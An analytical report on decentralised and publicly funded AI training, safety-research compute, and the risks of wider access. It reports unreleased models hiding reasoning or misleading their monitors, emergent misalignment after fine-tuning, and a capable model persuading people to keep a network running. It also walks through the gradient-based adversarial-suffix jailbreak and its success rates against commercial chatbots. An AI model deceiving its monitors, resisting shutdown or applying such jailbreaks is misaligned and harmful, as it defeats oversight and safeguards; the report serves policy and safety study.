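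FlexOlmo gives each data owner control over its own part of the model, called an expert. The owner chooses the expert's training data, decides when to train it and can remove it from the model if the operator honours the agreement. Owners do not choose the public model on which every expert depends, and they cannot stop the operator from admitting a rival. An owner that objects to the model as a whole can withdraw its expert, but the rest will work almost as well without it, so threatening to leave gives the owner little influence unless its data are hard to replace.

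### How Gauntlet chooses among strangers

Tapestry and FlexOlmo can vet their members, but Covenant AI accepted updates from people it could not identify. Some might send random numbers to collect a reward, and others might copy another participant's work. Covenant AI therefore used Gauntlet, a scoring system that its researchers had described in 2025 and tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

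A computer called a validator first runs quick checks. It confirms that the update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the contributor's copy of the model matches the shared one. It then takes some of the updates and tests each on a sample of text. If L is the model's loss, θ its current parameters, u the contributor's update and β a small step size, the score is

L(θ) − L(θ − β × u).

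A positive score means the update improved the model's predictions. For example, if the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004.

To catch copying, the validator gives each contributor different text to train on. An honest contributor's update should lower the loss more on that text than on text the contributor was not assigned, for example by 0.004 rather than 0.002. A copied update would not have this advantage on the text assigned to the copier. The validator keeps a running record of these comparisons because any one of them can be wrong by chance.

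Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because improvements get smaller as the model gets better. Gauntlet therefore ranks contributors against each other, using a rating method like those for online game players. It merges updates only from the highest-rated contributors.

Contributors earn tokens according to their scores, which are based on lowering the loss on the validator's text. This is a reasonable but narrow measure of useful training. An update could lower the average loss and still teach the model something harmful that the sample did not cover. Because the text is assigned, contributors also have no say over the data. A speaker of a small language who has a good private archive could not earn tokens by adding it.

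The tokens pay contributors for their work but do not give them a vote on the model. Under rules that Bittensor introduced in 2025, 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens went to contributors, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. Token holders can use their tokens to back particular validators, so influence over the network grows with wealth. A contributor who had rented eight B200 GPUs would probably have had to sell tokens to cover the bill.

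Covenant AI made the remaining decisions. It chose the architecture and the training text, wrote the scoring rules and set the schedule. Anyone could join the run without approval, unlike in a project with an approved list of participants, but a contributor who disliked the choice of data could only disconnect.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

According to Templar, the company was building three platforms on Bittensor: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for supplying computing power, and Grail for reinforcement learning. It left the network in April 2026, alleging that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, effectively controlled a system that was supposed to be decentralised. Steeves denied this.

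Later events give some support to each side. Covenant AI could leave without anyone's permission, and people who had downloaded Covenant-72B could keep using it. But the subnet stayed behind, and Steeves soon relaunched it as Teutonic, which shows that one founder could quickly take the lead in setting a new direction. This does not prove the broader charge, because he may simply have been the first to take over an abandoned project, and being able to do that is different from being able to force somebody out.

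To settle such a dispute, it would help to know who can change the network's software, who holds the largest stakes and who can redirect the rewards. The number of computers doesn't help, because a network can have thousands of independent machines and still depend on a few people for all three. The contributors were in a weaker position than either side. They could follow Covenant AI, stay with Steeves or switch off their machines, but supplying the chips had not given them a vote on the split.

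### Comparison with a public committee

Researchers who receive computing time through the American NAIRR programme make nearly all the decisions about their models themselves, although having a committee award time on a public computer looks less democratic than a network anyone can join. Reviewers and suppliers decide who gets time, and researchers have no automatic role in that decision.

The table shows who makes each decision. The entries for Tapestry describe its plans and the AI Alliance's general rules, since the project has not yet built its base model.

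| Decision | NAIRR allocation | Tapestry | FlexOlmo | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Grant holder | Partners for their own data, the centre for the shared collection | Owners for their own experts, the institute for the public model | Covenant AI |
| Design | Grant holder | The centre | The institute | Covenant AI |
| Admission | Reviewers and suppliers | Not settled | Whoever assembles the model | Automatic scoring under Covenant AI's rules |
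| Safety testing | Grant holder | Working group to define the evidence | Whoever assembles the model | Covenant AI |
| Release | Grant holder, who must share results openly | Open by default, with exceptions from the board | Whoever assembles the model, though owners can withhold their experts | Covenant AI |
| Credit and income | Mostly the grant holder | Not settled | Left to agreements with owners | Tokens according to score |

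The public committee spreads control across many separate projects, each with its own small model. A joint project can build a larger model, but its members must accept a single set of choices. A researcher who wants to test an unusual design will usually have more freedom with 10,000 GPU-hours from a committee than as one member of a run a hundred times that size. A country that wants a capable model in its own language needs more than a small allocation, and a vote on the shared model's data could be more useful to it than complete control of a weak model.

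These projects share decisions about safety testing least. An owner in FlexOlmo can withdraw its own expert, and a Tapestry partner can refuse to deploy the base model at home, but neither can stop the organisers from releasing the rest. To give members that power, a project would need to agree before training on who runs the tests, who sees the results and how many objections would block a release. Agreement will be much harder once members have paid for a model and want to use it.

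## The argument that wider access makes AI safer

Joint projects give most of their members little power over safety testing. Many supporters of wider access expect it to make AI safer in another way, by letting outsiders do safety research of their own. This research covers how AI systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to keep them acting as their developers intend, a problem known as alignment. The argument has four premises:

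1. Independent researchers lack the computing power or the model access that safety research needs.
2. Programmes that widen access reach the people who would do this research.
3. Developers act on what outsiders find.
4. Spreading the ability to build AI stops a few companies or governments from gaining harmful amounts of power.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, holds the first view. Its *Compute Cluster* argues that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work because large models are expensive and hard to run. Governments act on the second view. The UK AI Security Institute is a state body that tests models and funds research. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it expects its grants to remove barriers that have held back alignment research. In the United States, NSF includes "interpretability, security and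 trust" among the goals of NAIRR.

OpenAI comes close to the third. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds that outside work would matter most if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. Glaese's statement does not commit the company to using what independent teams find.

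Some charitable funders support the claim about power. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns that concentrating computing, talent and decision-making could undermine safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* holds that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it. The claim about power could be true even if outside research achieved nothing, but the case for research fails if any of the first three premises is false.

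### What safety research costs

A good deal of published safety work needs only a few GPUs. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports using 153 GPU-hours in total on a machine with eight A100s, less than a day's work for that machine. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, with four GPUs, could have done the same project in about two days. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a way to train reasoning models to behave safely, used two H100s for all its experiments. One group that used the CAIS cluster spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful instructions.

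These are only three examples, and published papers are necessarily ones that researchers had the resources to complete. Surveys in which AI researchers worry more about talent than about computing power have a similar problem, because a safety researcher who gave up on a question years ago for lack of computing power would not report a shortage today. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found few differences on this point between universities and industry. One explanation, which the survey team gave in an interview with AIhub, is that academics without much computing power had already moved into subjects that need little of it. CSET found that the researchers who use the most computing power also worry most about not having enough.

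One such question is whether developers can make a model safer by removing dangerous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after 300 million tokens of relevant text. Researchers can't answer this question by fine-tuning an existing model, because it has already been trained on the dangerous text.

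At six FLOP per parameter per token, training each model takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 16,000 H100-hours at 40 percent of the chip's rated speed. Comparing two models takes 32,000 hours, which would cost about $64,000 at two dollars an hour and last almost eleven months on four H100s. Most university groups can't run an experiment of this size, but one of the UK's Innovator awards would easily cover it, so public computing could make a real difference here.

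Few safety researchers seem to want much more than that. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, has up to $160 million to spend, $52 million of which depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* nevertheless promises "no large training runs". Resolution plans to buy GPUs for small and medium experiments and pay for AI models that help its staff with theoretical work. An allocation on a public supercomputer does not cover the use of those models unless it includes credits for a company's models.

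### Research that needs the strongest models

Open-weight models suit many kinds of safety research better than commercial products. Researchers can inspect a model's internal calculations as it runs, retrain it, remove its safeguards, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Some are also fairly close to closed models in capability. The UK AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

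That gap is between models the public can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their products. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills's interviews with more than two dozen people are good evidence of what insiders fear, but no outsider can examine the models to check.

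If a behaviour appears only in those models, extra GPUs won't help an outsider study it. The table gives examples of what different questions require.

| Research question | What the researcher needs | Would free GPU time be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent a statement it knows is false? | The parameters of a fairly capable model | Yes, with an open-weight model |
| Does filtering the training text remove dangerous knowledge? | Enough chips to train a model from scratch | Yes, if the grant is large enough |
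| Can users get past a product's safeguards? | Use of the product, and permission to attack it | No |
| Does the newest internal model deceive its monitors? | The model, its written reasoning and details of its training | No |

For the last two rows, the developer decides what outsiders may do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access often means only sending questions to a model and reading its answers. A thorough assessment would need more, such as a version of the model without the usual refusals, permission to fine-tune the model, and information about its training. Some evaluators have received a version without refusals or a view of the model's reasoning, but at the company's discretion. Evaluations are also hard to compare because companies and evaluators report access inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026)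 proposes standard levels of access based on how far evaluators can get into the model, what they are told about it, and how long they have.

A lack of computing power therefore holds back safety research that needs roughly thousands to hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. Research that needs less goes ahead anyway, and work on the strongest models depends on developers agreeing to structured access, meaning use under set conditions.

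### How much of the computing reaches safety research

The first NAIRR call was for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", as MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reports. The 35 winning projects included work on the safety of language models, but also a model for aquatic sciences and a project on identifying farm pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

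NSF's totals for NAIRR and the British evaluation's count of university projects on AIRR cover every subject, with no separate figure for safety research. They therefore don't show whether these programmes reach many of the people the argument is about. A count of safety projects would also depend on what qualifies as safety research. CAIS set up its cluster for safety alone, and the work it lists there includes a lie detector for language models, tests of whether AI systems seek power, and software that spots malicious Android apps. Someone worried about losing control of AI might count only the first two.

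Dedicated schemes are easier to assess. The largest public one is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with partners in several countries. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, they ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's researchers.

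More than nine in ten applicants received nothing, but this is weak evidence of a chip shortage because the grants also pay for staff and time, and some of the winning projects probably need few GPUs. For instance, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have more use for computing, since they plan to test a more predictable training method at a meaningful scale.

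In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. The project's website now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. For a researcher planning a three-year project, that uncertainty may be a bigger problem than the size of the grant.

Other schemes offer chip time or credits directly. At CAIS, new outside applicants for the cluster must already have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Anthropic gives its research fellows $15,000 a month for computing, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for work on open-weight models. Nvidia made the largest pledge in October 2026, promising British academic laboratories computing worth $250 million over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million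 in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the computing is for research on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The next table converts the dollar amounts to H100-hours at two dollars per hour.

| Scheme | Offer | Approximate chip time |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | 256 A100s, shared | 2.2 million A100-hours a year |
| Anthropic fellowship | $15,000 a month per fellow | 7,500 H100-hours a month |
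| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | 25,000 H100-hours |
| Nvidia's British pledge | $50 million a year | 25 million H100-hours a year |

Nvidia's pledge would keep about 2,850 H100s running all year, roughly half as many chips as Isambard-AI has, though the actual number depends on how Nvidia prices its own product. Even so, it would be enough for hundreds of experiments like the filtering study every year, and British universities may not have enough people to design experiments that use all the chips.

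Several other funders give mainly money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023. Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind Resolution's grant, planned to spend about $40 million through a single call in 2025, on anything from credits to new organisations. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the British government has also given up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems from AI failures.

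Much of this support comes from companies whose products the researchers may need to criticise. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. The institute and its expert reviewers chose the projects, which gives the researchers some protection, but a fellow whose computing comes directly from Anthropic has less.

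### Whether developers act on outside findings

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automatic way to get past the safeguards of chatbots, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of apparently meaningless text to a harmful request. The string starts as filler, and a program then improves it in a loop:

1. It uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help.
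2. It tries a selection of these replacements and measures how likely agreement has become.
3. It keeps the best version and starts again.

The program needs the model's parameters to calculate gradients, so the team ran it on open models derived from Meta's Llama. They looked for strings that worked on 25 harmful requests and several models at once, then tried them on 388 new requests to commercial products. At least one of several strings got a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 for 86.6 percent of the requests, from GPT-4 for 46.9 percent and from Claude 2 for 2.1 percent. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of the requests and GPT-4 to 8.0 percent.

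CAIS lists the paper among those its free cluster supported. The team warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. Will Knight reported in *Wired* that each company blocked the specific strings in the paper but had not found a general defence. Each step in the argument happened in this case, from free computing to a change in commercial products. But the first change was narrow, because anyone with an open model could run the program again and get new strings.

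Outsiders have had a deeper effect by inventing a training method. Developers commonly teach a chatbot which answers people prefer by first training a second model to score answers, then using reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the second model is unnecessary. Their method trains directly on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, by reducing

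loss = −log σ(β × [(log p(good) − log p₀(good)) − (log p(bad) − log p₀(bad))]).

p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 5 and lowers that of the bad one by 5, the bracket becomes 10. With β at 0.1, β times the bracket is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

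The Stanford team's largest models had only about six billion parameters. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated the new method's summaries above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for summaries from the usual reinforcement learning at its best setting. Meta then used the method for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Its engineers reported that the method took less computing than reinforcement learning on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to adopt it. Companies may be much less willing to adopt a safety measure that makes a product slower or more expensive.

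Sometimes a developer responds with more research. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

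Within months, OpenAI researchers traced the effect to particular patterns of activity inside the model, one of which they linked to a "toxic persona". They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. The outsiders could not have looked inside GPT-4o themselves, because OpenAI does not release the model's parameters. Their finding changed what OpenAI studied, but it is harder to tell from published research whether it changed how the company trains its products.

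Well-known successes like these don't show how often developers ignore outside work. They do suggest that developers readily adopt findings that cost them almost nothing or save them money, such as a string to block or a cheaper training method. Mills reports that some employees at the frontier companies fear executives will choose profits over safety. If they are right, companies are least likely to act on the outside findings that matter most, such as evidence that they should delay a model, unless regulators or the public press them to.

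### Whether wider access limits anyone's power

Power over AI can be concentrated among companies, among states, or both. Concentration can be measured by squaring each party's share and adding the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly and a smaller number the more widely control is spread. Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of the market, five in the United States and five in China. The figure is 0.1 for companies and 0.5 for countries. If every company splits in half, the company figure falls to 0.05 but the country figure stays at 0.5. A programme that helps more American start-ups train models could therefore weaken the largest American companies without making other countries any less dependent on the United States.

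Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models under collective ownership could keep people and nations from losing economic and political power. But they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can quickly adopt any useful technique a decentralised project invents. Results so far fit that expectation. In 2026 Covenant-72B roughly matched a model Meta had released in 2023. The open-weight models that trail the leading models by only a few months come from well-funded companies that choose to publish their parameters, so pooling volunteers' or start-ups' chips has done little to produce them.

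How much the delay matters depends on the kind of power. A company that raises its prices, bans a newspaper or demands a customer's data has less power over people who can switch to a model from six months ago, since most office work, teaching and medical paperwork would go on much as before. A ministry that runs its own model can also keep its services going if a foreign supplier cuts it off. For these purposes a model two or three years old may be good enough, and being able to adapt and run it matters more than being able to train the next one.

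A lagging model gives much less protection against a company or government that uses AI to attack computer networks, run a military campaign or speed up its own research. The defender's model has to cope with the attacker's, which may be one that nobody outside that company or government has seen.

A fixed delay can also become more serious over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI does more and more of AI research. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold, and research speed rises with its square root, by a factor of 2.8. Better models also make the same compute ten times as productive by the end. Together, these make progress about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. A rival six months behind would then lag by far more capability than a rival with the same delay a year earlier. The scenario's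 numbers are assumed, but anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research has reason to doubt that a follower can act as a check on the leader.

States that cannot catch up have other sources of influence. The Astralis Foundation notes that middle powers help supply chips and build data centres, and that they could serve as independent evaluators or as neutral verifiers of agreements between the United States and China. A country with a modest budget might gain more by making itself essential in one of these areas than by training a national model. Evaluation still takes computing power and skilled people, so public computing could support that work too.

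A national model can also concentrate power at home. If one ministry owns the only capable model in a country's language, its citizens may depend less on a foreign company and more on their own government. Wider access reduces that danger only if universities, newspapers and opposition parties can build AI too, and each new builder might also misuse it.

### The same chips can speed up capabilities

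Extra computing power could also make AI more capable before anyone has made it safe. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, and that outsiders find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. The Stanford training method, for example, helps developers make a model follow people's wishes, which includes refusing dangerous requests, but it also makes a more useful product at a lower cost.

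Supporters of wider access can reply that a small addition matters more to a small field than to a large one. In the reference case, Gan assumes that a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Moving safety's share from 5 to 6 percent would increase safety compute by 20 percent. Even if half of the added work also helped capabilities, the effect would be like raising capability research's share from 50 to 50.5 percent, which is a 1 percent increase in its compute.

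The reply is reasonable for most projects, but it rests on the assumption that the benefit to capabilities is proportional to the chips used. The Stanford team used small models, and some of the largest developers could then apply the idea to every model they trained. One such result can outweigh hundreds of projects that have no such effect. Gan finds that a laboratory loses little by fixing safety's share of compute in advance, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities, in which case the loss changes a good deal.

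Funders can choose topics where the overlap is likely to be small. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, invites researchers to test whether fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while barely improving its ability to attack them.

A general programme has less control over the balance. If it divided its hours between safety and capabilities in the same proportion as industry, both would grow by the same percentage and safety would remain at least as far behind. On Gan's figures, it would have to give safety more than one hour for every ten it gives capability research to shift the balance towards safety. A scheme like the Alignment Project easily exceeds that ratio, but the published totals for NAIRR and AIRR are not detailed enough to show whether they do. Many public projects, such as the one on farm pests, do little for either safety or capabilities.

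## The argument that wider access makes AI more dangerous

Not everyone who gains access to computing power will use it to study farm pests or AI safety. The argument that wider access makes AI more dangerous has four premises:

1. More people and organisations will be able to reach dangerous capabilities.
2. Some of them will be careless or malicious.
3. Defences will not keep pace.
4. Nobody can easily oversee, stop or recall a model that many parties trained.

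Kryś and colleagues hold a cautious version of the first, that decentralised training could become a major way for AI capabilities to spread, along with better algorithms, more efficient chips and distillation (training one model to imitate another). For the second, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Miles Brundage and co-authors (2018) and Elizabeth Seger and co-authors (2023), who warned that malicious people would misuse models with public parameters.

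Fewer people defend the third premise outright. Kapoor and colleagues accept it for fake sexual images of real people but not for automated searches for software flaws. Kryś and colleagues leave the question open and want more research on how society can withstand misuse.

The fourth comes from inside the industry. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) calls the lack of an off-switch the core risk of the kind of training that Long's own company, Pluralis, is developing, but still concludes that decentralisation makes AI safer overall.

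### One mistaken judgement is enough

People who mean well can still do harm through carelessness. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Even if most members see that a step is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one of them misjudges it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

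Suppose each of N actors could release a harmful AI model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 2 percent, the chance is about 10 percent with 5 actors and 64 percent with 50. It passes 50 percent at 35 actors, even though no actor has become less careful.

The curse is strongest where reasonable people disagree, because p, the chance that an actor misjudges a release, is higher when the harm is less obvious. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. In that model, p is 2 percent when the harm is fairly obvious, at about twice the standard deviation of the errors. If the harm is only half a standard deviation, p rises to 31 percent, and there is an 84 percent chance that at least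 one of five actors goes ahead.

In a shared training run, the software determines N, the number of parties that could publish the model without anyone else's consent. Every active node in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy of the model, and Lidin and colleagues report an average of 24.4 active nodes. If Covenant AI had decided to keep the model private, up to about 24 node owners could still have published it. With 24 owners and a 2 percent chance of each publishing it, the chance of a release would have been 38 percent. A contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of seven parts and could not have published the whole model alone.

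### Shared errors and shared decisions

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI. Developers read the same research and often run the same tests, so they may overlook the same dangers. The table shows how much this matters when each actor has a 2 percent chance of error. In the middle column, half of that chance comes from a flaw in a test that everyone uses, and the rest from the actor's own mistakes.

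| Actors | Chance of release if errors are independent | If half the error is shared | If all the error is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 2% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make its most obvious remedy, a majority vote, less reliable. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone able to take the step should vote and accept the majority's decision. If five actors err independently, the vote goes wrong only when at least three of them are wrong at once, a chance of about 1 in 13,000. If half the error comes from a shared test, the vote goes wrong about 1 time in 100, because the flawed test misleads everyone together. A group deciding on a release would therefore gain more from a second, different test than from extra voters who rely on the first.

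The people able to act may also be more inclined than others to do so. Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who thinks a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means is skewed in its favour. A network for training powerful models will probably attract people who already think such models should be widely available.

When a vote is impossible, each actor can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model with two actors, each should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation. With four actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

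The main objection to this argument is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, so some excess unilateral action could have been a useful correction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, takes the objection further.

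Giving every partner a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of 50 partners has a 2 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it. A joint project that wants to prevent dangerous releases would do better to require a certain number of objections than to let any one member block a release.

### Oversight

Rules that rely on large, visible data centres are harder to apply to training spread across many places. Kryś and colleagues worry that governments could lose track of who is training what, and Epoch AI agrees that decentralised projects limit the reach of such rules.

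How serious this is depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, argue that the fears are overstated. They point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even when they spread the work over several sites. They mainly discuss large companies linking their own data centres, which is distributed rather than decentralised training. But their argument also applies to networks of small contributors, because spreading out the chips does not reduce the number a model needs.

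Kryś and colleagues agree that total compute still matters, and say cost is another obstacle. Ultra-fast memory alone can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, and training methods that need less communication do not make that memory cheaper. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across locations than pre-training, which could weaken the argument from total compute. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, as saying this is highly uncertain.

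### The missing off-switch

People who worry about the off-switch may mean the ability to stop a training run, shut down a finished model, or recover copies that have already spread.

The organisers of the large decentralised runs have so far kept the power to stop training. Covenant AI's software selected which updates entered the model. In Pluralis-8B, only the company's own machines averaged the parameters, and a program it ran, the Authorizer, admitted new nodes. Either organiser could have ended its run by turning these systems off. But the network can still train another model after an organiser stops its own. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, Jacob Steeves restarted training on the same subnet within days.

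Stopping a finished model may be harder if it runs on a network of independent owners. In a data centre, a few people can cut the power. In the network Long describes, the model works as long as the remaining machines hold all of its parts. Suppose a model has seven parts, like Pluralis-8B, and 40 people hold a copy of each part. If nine in ten of them disconnect at random, the chance that at least one copy of every part remains is

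(1 − 0.9^40)^7 ≈ 90 percent.

The model would serve far fewer users, but it would still work. Owners who earn money from it would also have a reason to stay connected. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to supply more machines.

A network that could run large models on scattered machines would be harder to restrain than an ordinary open-weight model. Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model on a large scale takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in data centres and cost more than most people can afford, so governments have somewhere to intervene. A scattered network would remove that option. Long cites Petals, a volunteer project that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to read along but far too slow to run thousands of AI agents.

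No one can recall a model after its parameters are public. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can stop offering the file but cannot delete other people's copies, see how they use the model, or prevent them from training away its safeguards. Covenant AI published its final model and several earlier versions under an Apache licence, so nobody can recall those either. The same is true of an open-weight model that one company trained alone, so this part of the argument is an objection to publishing parameters, however the developer obtained the chips.

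Long answers this concern by proposing models that nobody can extract from the network. Each contributor would hold one part, and assembling the whole would take at least as much computing as training it again. A malicious person could not remove the safeguards from a private copy, because any change would need agreement across the network. Long also expects public training data and code to make hidden flaws easier to find, and shared ownership to reduce the pressure to race.

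These benefits are less certain than Long suggests. *Agora*, the Pluralis team's paper, states that no single party ever holds all of the parameters. But Pluralis's own machines helped average every section of the model and saved copies for newcomers to download, so the company could presumably have assembled it. Published data and code also don't show what a model has learned. Long claims that publishing them removes the risk of deliberately planted flaws, but that claim is too strong when strangers supply the updates. Shared ownership will also do little to slow a race until pooled projects can compete with the companies in it.

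Keeping a model inside the network also makes the off-switch problem worse. Contributors would earn money only while the network ran, and outside researchers could not download the model to look for dangers.

### The reply from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They propose six steps for estimating it:

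1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. None of the six alone could show that open-weight models had increased the danger to society, though being incomplete did not make the studies wrong.

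In their own two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, nobody had shown that attackers were using open-weight models, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. For the fake images, users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, the models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, and removing the models from circulation was no longer feasible.

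The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and is too old to rely on. It rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open-weight models now do about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released a few months earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Somebody needs to repeat the assessment with current models. The conclusion about images is more reliable today because it depended less on how capable the models were.

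The method does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out scenarios in which AI itself takes control, where a missing off-switch is most alarming. A low marginal risk of fraud or hacking therefore does not address Long's worry.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5 percent compared with the one before, no single release looks important, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.7. Assessors can detect this growth by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

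Kryś and colleagues recommend the marginal-risk approach for decentralised AI but do not say whether decentralisation is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and good enough defences are possible. A long delay gives defenders time to prepare, but for some harms, such as the fake images, extra time has not produced a good defence. Capabilities that enable those harms are dangerous even if a volunteer project reaches them years after everyone else.

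### What a compute pool adds in late 2026

For most kinds of misuse, the obvious comparison for a model built through wider access is the best model that anyone can already download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months. Mozilla promotes open technology and so would like the gap to be small, but its report draws on outside data and agrees fairly well with Raschka's estimate.

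When Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, it roughly matched a model from 2023. INTELLECT-2 was built by further training an existing open-weight model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it did worse than that original model, though they are unsure whether decentralised training was the cause.

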